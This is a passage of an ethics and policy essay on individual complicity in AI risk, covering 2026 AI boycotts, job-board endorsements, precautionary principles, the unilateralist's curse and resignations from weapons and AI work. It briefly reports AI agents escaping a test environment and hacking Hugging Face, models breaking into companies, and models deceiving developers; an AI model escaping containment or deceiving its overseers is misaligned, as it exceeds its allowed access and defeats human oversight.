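If a company creates a 10 percent chance of extinction, or 820 million expected deaths, and its customers are responsible in proportion to what they spend in a year, a $20 subscription accounts for about three deaths. But, as with employees, that share is not the difference the customer makes, because a company with more than $200 billion in the bank will not train a smaller model when one customer leaves. Nobody can say whether the true effect is a thousandth of that share, a millionth, or nothing. Even a thousandth would be a lot of harm to cause for help with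 email, so someone who puts the risk that high can't dismiss the question just because a subscription costs little.

### The consumer boycotts of 2026

The best-known AI boycott of 2026, QuitGPT, asks people to cancel ChatGPT. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes a youth-led movement concerned about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Much of the anger is about party politics. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million each to a group supporting President Trump and a group campaigning for AI deregulation. Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign against technology companies that began in February, recommends QuitGPT and passes on its organisers' advice that the best boycotts are narrow and easy.

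By June, QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. But many people use ChatGPT without paying, and some who pledged may not have cancelled. The number of pledges was also less than 0.1% of the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in October 2025.

Boycotting only OpenAI makes sense as a protest against its politics, but not as a way to reduce the risk of extinction, because a customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini only moves money from one competitor in the race to another. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a broader boycott the day after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) wants companies to stop building, or at least releasing, AI that nobody can trust to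 follow instructions, and would end the boycott once they solved that problem. Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but warns of engineered diseases, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Marcus responds to the objection that China would carry on regardless by arguing that the United States should make a deal with China.

Past boycotts have a mixed record. Broccardo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly achieved their organisers' aims. They also cite evidence that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation rather than by reducing its sales. An AI boycott might therefore influence executives or politicians even if revenue kept climbing, provided that people cancelled publicly and said why, since the company would otherwise have no reason to connect the cancellations with safety.

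Broccardo and colleagues also think a boycott by highly qualified workers is more likely to succeed than one by customers, since a company can find new customers more easily than new experts. That is a strong practical reason for critics to care more about who works at an AI company than about who pays for its chatbot.

### Is it different to use AI for safety work?

A researcher who studies how Claude deceives people has to use Claude. The payment supports Anthropic slightly, but the findings may help regulators, rival developers and the public. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, such a customer contributes very little and does not share the company's purpose, so the benefits of the research have little blame to outweigh.

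The defence is weaker when someone uses the model only for convenience. A campaigner who writes leaflets with ChatGPT could write them without it, or could run an open-weight model on their own computer and pay the developer nothing. The campaigner may still be right to use ChatGPT to save time, but the time saved has to justify the payment, whether or not the work is called "safety".

Some users could try to offset what they spend by giving the same amount to groups that campaign for limits on AI. If donating $240 a year does more good than paying Anthropic $240 does harm, the two payments together make the world safer. That will satisfy people who judge acts by their results, but not those who think that paying the company is taking part in a wrong, because in their view a good deed doesn't cancel it.

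### Should a careers organisation advertise OpenAI's jobs?

An endorsement can help a company get money and labour, though it provides neither itself. Outsiders can't inspect a model's training or read most of the internal safety evidence, so they rely on people who seem well informed. When a famous scientist joins an advisory board, or a safety researcher appears on stage with an executive, it suggests that someone competent has looked at the company's work and has no serious objection.

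A joint statement can help both AI companies and their critics. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Their signatures made the warning much harder to dismiss, and *Do not accept*, a website that campaigns against the companies, now cites the statement as evidence of the danger. But appearing beside respected scientists also helped the executives look as if they took the risk seriously while their companies continued to develop AI.

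The longest argument about endorsement concerns the job board that 80,000 Hours runs for people who want careers that do good. Some of the jobs should directly reduce a serious problem, while others are listed because they would teach useful skills. In 2023 one user complained that readers could not tell which were which. In an informal online poll with 140 votes, 55 percent said they had not known the board listed both kinds and thought it mattered. 80,000 Hours explained its reasons for listing jobs more clearly and planned to mark the organisations it thought most promising. The user was mostly satisfied, but in August 2026 judged the board misleading again.

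That complaint was about honesty with applicants. The user argued that a person may reasonably take a harmful job in the hope of doing good later, but that it is wrong to send other people into one without telling them. It is also unclear how many readers of a public job board are well placed to reform OpenAI from within, especially when the job description doesn't mention that aim.

The dispute intensified in 2024, after OpenAI's superalignment researchers resigned and its restrictive exit agreements became public. Critics asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board entirely. Some wanted working on AGI to become shameful, and thought that was impossible while anyone trying to bring it about advertised the jobs. The board's manager replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that a listing recommended a particular job without endorsing the employer.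 The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and linked them to an article on the arguments for and against joining an AI company. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop thieves from copying its models, and that the world would be safer if it succeeded.

Endorsing a job is different from endorsing the employer, but readers may not notice the difference. A young engineer who sees OpenAI on a list of ways to help the world may well conclude that OpenAI is helping the world. Prominent warnings beside each job would reduce that risk more than a link to a long article would.

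If 80,000 Hours stopped listing safety jobs, OpenAI would still fill them, perhaps with people who cared less about safety. This is the older chemist's argument to George, applied to advertising a job rather than taking it. The argument is strongest for the few jobs whose holders can decide whether an alarming test result delays a model. In routine jobs, a worried employee and an indifferent one would do much the same work, so listing those jobs may do more for the company's reputation than for safety.

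A company can't replace an endorser as easily as it can a small investor or customer. Any buyer's $60 is worth the same to it, but approval matters more when it comes from an organisation that conscientious engineers already trust. 80,000 Hours could use that to bargain, for example by listing a safety team's vacancies only if the company published how much computing power the team had actually received.

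## If governments should be cautious, must individuals refuse?

Nobody can prove that superintelligence would be catastrophic, or that it would be safe. The precautionary principle, a well-known guide for governments in such cases, holds that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved it will occur. Critics of AI companies often appeal to the principle, but it was designed for regulators, who have far more power than an engineer choosing a job.

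### Weak and strong precaution

The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This leaves open how much they should do. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, not on the public. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to cases like asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease.

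The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle as a truism. He rejects a strong version that requires regulation of any possible risk to health or safety, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Slow drug approval protects some patients from untested medicines but denies others a medicine that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. An AI ban might likewise delay cures or let a hostile government build superintelligence first, so the strong version would forbid the ban as well as the AI.

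Defenders of strong precaution think Sunstein attacks a version that few people hold. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs argues that the principle mainly shifts the burden of proof, so that firms must investigate the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt, and that it need not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply is fair, but regulators still need a rule for when precaution should take priority.

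### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin requires the first, which means giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. So Gardiner borrowed conditions from John Rawls that limit maximin to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the riskier options have unacceptable outcomes. He also required that the threat be realistic.

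AI fits Gardiner's condition about probabilities fairly well, because informed estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to 70 percent and there are no past cases to check them against. But anyone who trusts a figure of 10 percent enough to multiply it by the world's population doesn't need Gardiner's rule, because they can already decide by expected value.

The claim that people care little about the gains is much harder to defend. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and people with those diseases care a great deal about that. The condition is easier to meet if some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, which is how Jonas regarded the end of humanity. It also depends on what people would give up. A ban on all AI would sacrifice far more than a ban on superintelligence that let researchers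 keep using today's models in medicine.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but maximin helps only if some option avoids it. A worldwide ban that governments could enforce might avoid it. If one company stopped and a rival carried on, the worst case would still be extinction, so the company could not use maximin to decide whether to stop. Gardiner's rule therefore supports a collective ban much better than it supports one company's withdrawal.

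Models have already broken into real companies, so the idea that people could lose control of them has some basis in fact. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that a break-in falls far short of human extinction.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precaution can't be reduced to one rule, and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does. That seems right about everyday caution, since a captain in fog has more choices than sailing on or staying in port.

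### How much precaution is proportionate?

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) adds a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule out that precaution. Efficiency means choosing the precaution with the smallest downsides from those that pass this test.

A government that forbade anything with a conceivable chance of causing extinction would also have to forbid a ban on AI, because a superintelligence might have stopped some future plague. Steel proposes raising the standard of evidence, but only as far as needed to remove this contradiction. The government could, for example, count only dangers that scientists can already observe in an early form. Those would include models that deceive their developers, but probably not a plague that only a superintelligence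 could stop. If hostile governments were close to building superintelligence, that danger would count too, and the rule might then forbid a ban that bound only one country.

For efficiency, the government should then use the mildest measure that achieves the chosen level of safety. If inspections and a two-year pause would make people as safe as an indefinite ban, it should choose them over the ban. Most of the current dispute over AI policy is about whether any measure short of a ban would be enough.

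### Who has to prove what?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64 percent of people agreed with the Statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

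The Statement takes a strongly precautionary position, placing the whole burden on the people who want to build superintelligence. They would have to both convince scientists that it was safe and persuade the public to want it. Requiring public support addresses the complaint that nobody has agreed to the risk. But the Statement doesn't specify who would decide that a scientific consensus existed, or how large a majority would count as public buy-in.

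*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". Its unusually varied endorsers include trade union bodies, Christian leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. If lawmakers made human control a legal requirement, the burden would naturally fall on developers to show that people could still control what they built. Developers would not necessarily have to show that it was harmless, since a tool can be dangerous and still under human control.

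Dario Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not stop. In September 2026 he proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, and coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would add compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

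Amodei splits the burden of proof between companies and the government. Companies would have to supply evidence about their models, and the government could block a model's training or release if it found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, but work could continue until then. If scientists could not agree whether superintelligence was safe, the Statement's ban would stay in place, whereas work might still continue under Amodei's plan.

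Amodei's critics doubt that his measures match the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and easing off the accelerator when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland reports that his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though with great uncertainty.

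Lifland would rather see the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. This answers part of Amodei's objection, because the pause would be temporary and conditional. It would still be a gamble, because China could use the time to catch up.

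Another question is who should judge the evidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection by giving government the power to block models. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. Liability can't deter a company from causing extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

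### Can someone do what they want the law to forbid?

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. A longer voluntary wait would hold back only Anthropic, whereas a law would also bind its rivals. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which gave staff time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

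You can sometimes do less than you want the law to require without being a hypocrite. A rich voter can campaign for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money in the meantime, because she wants a scheme in which everyone pays a share, and her payment alone would achieve little of what the scheme is for. But a slaveholder who campaigned for abolition could not justify keeping slaves until the law passed, because he would be wronging particular people every day, whatever other slaveholders did. Whether an engineer can support a ban and keep training models depends on which of these cases the job resembles.

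The precautionary principle doesn't settle whether individuals must refuse. Governments acting together might remove the worst outcome, but an engineer who resigns usually can't, so maximin gives the engineer no more guidance than it gives a single company. The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin has proposed a version for individuals, under which they should do what a cautious person would do in the circumstances. Yet Coxon left Anthropic and Carlsmith joined it, although both are worried about AI.

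Philosophers have debated the same step from law to personal duty over climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a petrol-guzzling car just for fun. He believes that climate change is a serious problem and that governments must act, but he can find no sound principle that makes the drive wrong. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood a town, because the extra water would make the flood no worse.

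Sinnott-Armstrong also denies that people inherit duties their governments neglect. If a bridge becomes dangerous, the government should repair it. A citizen who drives over it every day should press the government to do so, but need not fill a single crack, even if the bridge would be safe once everyone filled one. He likewise thinks people's main duty on climate change is political. In his view, giving up Sunday drives may deserve praise, but it isn't wrong to keep taking them.

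Avram Hiller replied in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011) that a small chance of contributing to great harm still counts. He started from an estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions seriously harm one or two people. He argued that one Sunday drive's share of that harm is about as bad as ruining somebody's afternoon, and most people would agree it's wrong to ruin a stranger's afternoon for fun.

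In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome reached a similar conclusion by appealing to justice. He estimated that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country deprive other people of more than six months of healthy life in total. Broome thinks justice gives us a duty not to harm others like this for our own benefit, even if governments do nothing. But people can meet this duty by offsetting, which means paying to keep as much greenhouse gas out of the air as they put into it.

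### Is an engineer like a driver?

More than a billion people drive, while only a few thousand train the most capable AI models. Even the one-in-100-million increase in risk from the earlier example means 82 expected deaths, which is far worse than a ruined afternoon. A leading researcher who finds a way to train far stronger models is more like someone opening a floodgate than someone pouring a quart of water into the river. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument may therefore not excuse the people who do the most dangerous work, even if he is right about drivers.

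An engineer also cannot offset the harm the way a driver can offset emissions. Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air makes up almost exactly for releasing one. Nobody knows how much safety research would make up for a new training method, and the research might itself speed up AI development.

In other respects, the case against the driver is stronger than the case against the engineer. If a driver stays at home, nobody else makes the trip instead, although lower demand may make petrol slightly cheaper. A company can often find someone else to do at least part of the work an engineer turns down. Burning petrol also always warms the planet, while a job at an AI company might raise or lower the risk. Hiller's and Broome's arguments therefore count strongly against capabilities work that nobody else would do as well, and much less against safety work.

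Under Sinnott-Armstrong's position, AI staff would still have demanding duties. If their main duty is political, those who want a ban on superintelligence should press governments to pass one, and legislators are more likely to listen to them than to most citizens. They may also find it harder than drivers to campaign for a law while continuing to do what it would forbid. A Sunday drive does nothing to stop a climate law from passing, but faster progress in AI leaves legislators less time to act, so engineers who train stronger models could be making their own lobbying for limits harder.

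### The unilateralist's curse

People who worry about acting alone can learn from the *unilateralist's curse*, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act for everyone, whoever is most optimistic about acting makes the decision. For example, suppose several scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. All but one think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but the last one makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

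The curse does not require anyone to be selfish or biased. Imagine that launching a superintelligence would be a mistake with a true value of −1, and that each company estimates this value with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. Each company then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the launch a good idea. If there are *N* companies and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

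1 − 0.84^*N*.

That risk is 50 percent with four companies and 82 percent with ten. In reality, the companies read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent and adding companies raises the risk more slowly than in the model. But the model also leaves out that the companies expect to profit from a launch, which makes a mistaken launch more likely.

Bostrom and colleagues advise each member of such a group to suppose that their own decision is the one that matters. For a company thinking of launching, that would mean every other company had considered the question and declined, so it should suspect that its own estimate is too high. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of four decision-makers should hold back unless it is above 1.

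AI companies can object that this model assumes an act has the same value whoever does it. According to the race argument, the value depends on who acts, because a careful company's superintelligence would be safer than a reckless rival's. If the rival will build one anyway, superintelligence will exist whatever the careful company decides. The curse then applies to the company's judgment that its own version would be much safer, since every competitor can make the same judgment about itself.

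Another objection is that the world has often benefited from people who acted without permission. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends this view and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice. The objection has force for ordinary inventions, whose failures people can usually survive and correct, but much less for superintelligence, because history cannot contain an example of a mistake that killed everyone.

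The curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block something good, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member's veto can defeat a resolution that all the others support. A major power could do similar damage by staying out of an AI treaty that couldn't work without it. So could an engineer who refused to do a job that nobody else could do, if the project were in fact good.

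Most engineers have no such veto. If one of them wrongly concludes that a project is too dangerous and resigns, the company loses some labour and carries on. The curse therefore gives a lone refuser much less reason to defer to colleagues than it gives a lone builder. Refusers could stop a company if hundreds of them left together, but the decision would then rest on a judgment shared by many people rather than on that of the most pessimistic person.

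## What have refusals achieved?

Individuals have resigned from frontier AI companies over safety, and large groups have protested without leaving, but nobody has yet led hundreds of people out. Scientists and engineers earlier resigned and protested over bombs, missiles and drones. These cases, old and new, are the best evidence of what a refusal can do.

The usual terms for comparing such cases come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could leave, but exit can also remove the people most likely to complain. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the state railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to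 trucks and stopped complaining, and the government covered the lost revenue.

Hirschman also thought that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose failures harm everyone. A customer who switches from rail to trucks no longer suffers from late trains, but a researcher who quits an AI company can still die if that company loses control of a model, so the researcher has good reason to keep protesting from outside.

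### Scientists who refused weapons work

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds before Hiroshima. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his exit could not persuade anyone. The others tested the first bomb less than seven months later.

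In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why his colleagues on the Manhattan Project had stayed. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work and put off the moral argument until after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Protesting from inside the Manhattan Project was no more effective at the time than quitting. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first rejected public terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it.

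Rotblat's influence came later, through the Pugwash Conferences, which he helped to found in 1957. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control there in private, and their discussions probably helped governments to agree on the 1963 partial nuclear test ban. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Leaving Los Alamos gave him unusual moral standing, but Pugwash did not depend on that standing, since several scientists at the first conference had stayed on the bomb project until the end.

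The mathematician Norbert Wiener publicly refused to send one of his wartime reports to an aircraft company engineer who was working on guided missiles. The Atlantic Monthly printed his letter of refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*, and Wiener gave up military work. He conceded that the engineer could get the report elsewhere, so his refusal was only a "pro forma" protest, but he welcomed the chance to raise the issue. Two years later anyone could buy the report as a book. Wiener did not slow missile development, though people who write about scientists' responsibilities still cite the letter.

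### The physicists' boycott of Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the program. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed. They included some 3,700 professors and senior researchers, and more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments.

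The signers gave up a new source of grants, although many worked in fields that the programme would never have funded. Many other researchers wanted the money, and the programme's managers said that universities had sent them far more proposals than they could fund. The programme could therefore replace most of the labour that the boycott withheld.

The physicists' refusal mattered more as expert testimony. Reagan needed Congress to believe that the shield could work, and many of the people best able to judge were saying publicly that it could not. For 1987, Congress gave the Pentagon about a third less for the programme than it had requested, though still more than the year before. The United States never built the shield. The technical problems were severe and the Soviet Union soon collapsed, so the physicists can claim some credit for raising doubts in Congress, but not for ending the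 programme.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

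The employees deserve most of the credit for that decision, because Google had defended the contract until they objected. The decision also cost Google little immediate revenue. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, about 0.007% of its parent company's revenue that year, although executives had hoped it would lead to much larger contracts.

But the Pentagon continued with Maven, and Palantir and other companies took over the work. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. The protesters changed Google's conduct for almost seven years, but they did not keep the technology from the military.

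### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). A year later, OpenAI began losing people whose job was to reduce those dangers.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, as Lawfare reported, that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, so Leike's exit did not bring more resources to its work.

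Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, had a clearer effect. He refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and let him keep the shares. Kokotajlo deserves substantial credit for this, because he exposed a specific practice that the company could neither defend nor blame on its competitors.

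That August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left. Fortune (2024) named eight of them besides Leike and Sutskever, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. In January 2025, Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced that he had also left, and he called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). These departures did not stop OpenAI from building stronger models, but they made it harder for the company to present its safety record as uncontroversial.

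### Two resignations in February 2026

According to Tech Brew (2026), at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI quit publicly in one week of February 2026. Two of them gave very different reasons.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team and developed defences against bioterrorism, resigned and planned to study poetry. In his resignation letter, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Landymore complained that the letter was short on specifics, which left managers and regulators with little to correct. There is no sign that Sharma's departure made Anthropic more cautious, and later that month the company dropped its promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready.

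Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned because ChatGPT was starting to show advertisements. In the New York Times, she argued that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and she compared OpenAI's direction with Facebook's. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Her complaint was at least specific enough that readers could check whether OpenAI later misused what users had confided. It had nothing to do with extinction, so her resignation isn't evidence that insiders fear extinction.

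### The employees who protested and stayed

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By September, Nolan put the number above 1,300, and KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a republished CNN article, put it at nearly 1,400.

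The signers spoke out but did not threaten to resign or stop training models. Most of them probably risked little, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed too. They appealed to the government because none of the companies thought it could slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

The letter had some traceable influence. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he used the signers' phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to their letter. But he was one of the signers, so he may have helped shape the idea before he adopted it. The signers also asked for less than many critics want. They sought the means to slow development, not an immediate halt.

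### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He gave up his Anthropic shares after only four months there, so he could say that he no longer gained from raising the company's value, but he still had a stake in OpenAI, which he also accused of recklessness.

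Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt trapped in a race. He called Anthropic's reasoning a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that he believed the summer's break-ins had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He also suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

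Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on.

Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic confirmed parts of his account. Hubinger said that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe, and Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". Hubinger later clarified that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, its present models have little chance of gaining such power. Coxon's exit gave his colleagues an occasion to speak. Their support gave his warning more authority, because the company's head of alignment science is much harder to dismiss than a departing junior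 researcher.

The post had more than 150 million views within about two days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, although both had held more senior jobs. Timing explains part of the difference. Lichtenberg points out that AI had become a political issue by September, largely because of local opposition to data centres, while few people had been angry about them when Leike resigned. The attention may also have attracted more attention. People can find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so the higher view count does not make Coxon's warning more credible than Sharma's.

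Critics wanted more evidence from Coxon. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) objected that he had produced no documents, identified no dangerous project and proposed no legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really a whistleblower because he had revealed no non-public information.

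These critics are right that Coxon gave regulators nothing to investigate. But his main claim was about what AI developers believe and how competition affects them, and his colleagues' replies supported it better than a leaked email would have. He had also suggested a policy, though only in outline. Forlini herself credited him with giving up his shares, and thought his lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak without proving a case.

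### Did Coxon persuade the companies to slow down?

Four days after Coxon resigned, the leaders of the biggest AI companies called for slower development. Events in the weeks before his post make it less clear that he persuaded them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents escape a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 28 | More than 1,100 employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
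| July 29 | Sam Altman says he has discussed the "need" to slow down |
| September 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning superintelligence |
| September 7 | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he expects developers to slow down voluntarily |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis agree within nine hours |

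Altman wrote on September 12 that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as Day reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei said that faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him over several months. Coxon had also pointed to the summer's break-ins as evidence of danger. The same events may therefore have moved both Coxon and the executives, in which case the executives might have called for a slowdown even if he had stayed.

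They also had other reasons to speak. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes unpopular data centres, midterm elections 51 days away and legislators eager to act, and suggests that the companies may have hoped to avoid harsher rules by proposing their own. Coxon added to that pressure. Within about 48 hours of his post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

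Coxon probably affected when the leaders spoke and how many people listened. In *AISN #81* (2026), Hiscott and Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety report that public attention surged after his post and grew further with the leaders' statements. The case that he changed the leaders' minds is much weaker. Drafts of Amodei's essay from before September 8, or emails showing that the companies had already planned a joint statement, would count against it. An executive saying that they dropped the old position because of the resignation would support it.

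Even a complete answer would not show how much the statements mattered. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls would be exposed as an attempt at regulatory capture. OpenAI halted training later that month after an incident with one of its models, and its August pause came before Coxon resigned.

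### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

On October 3, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he had led transparency work on the safety team and been responsible for the safety reports that accompanied 12 launches.

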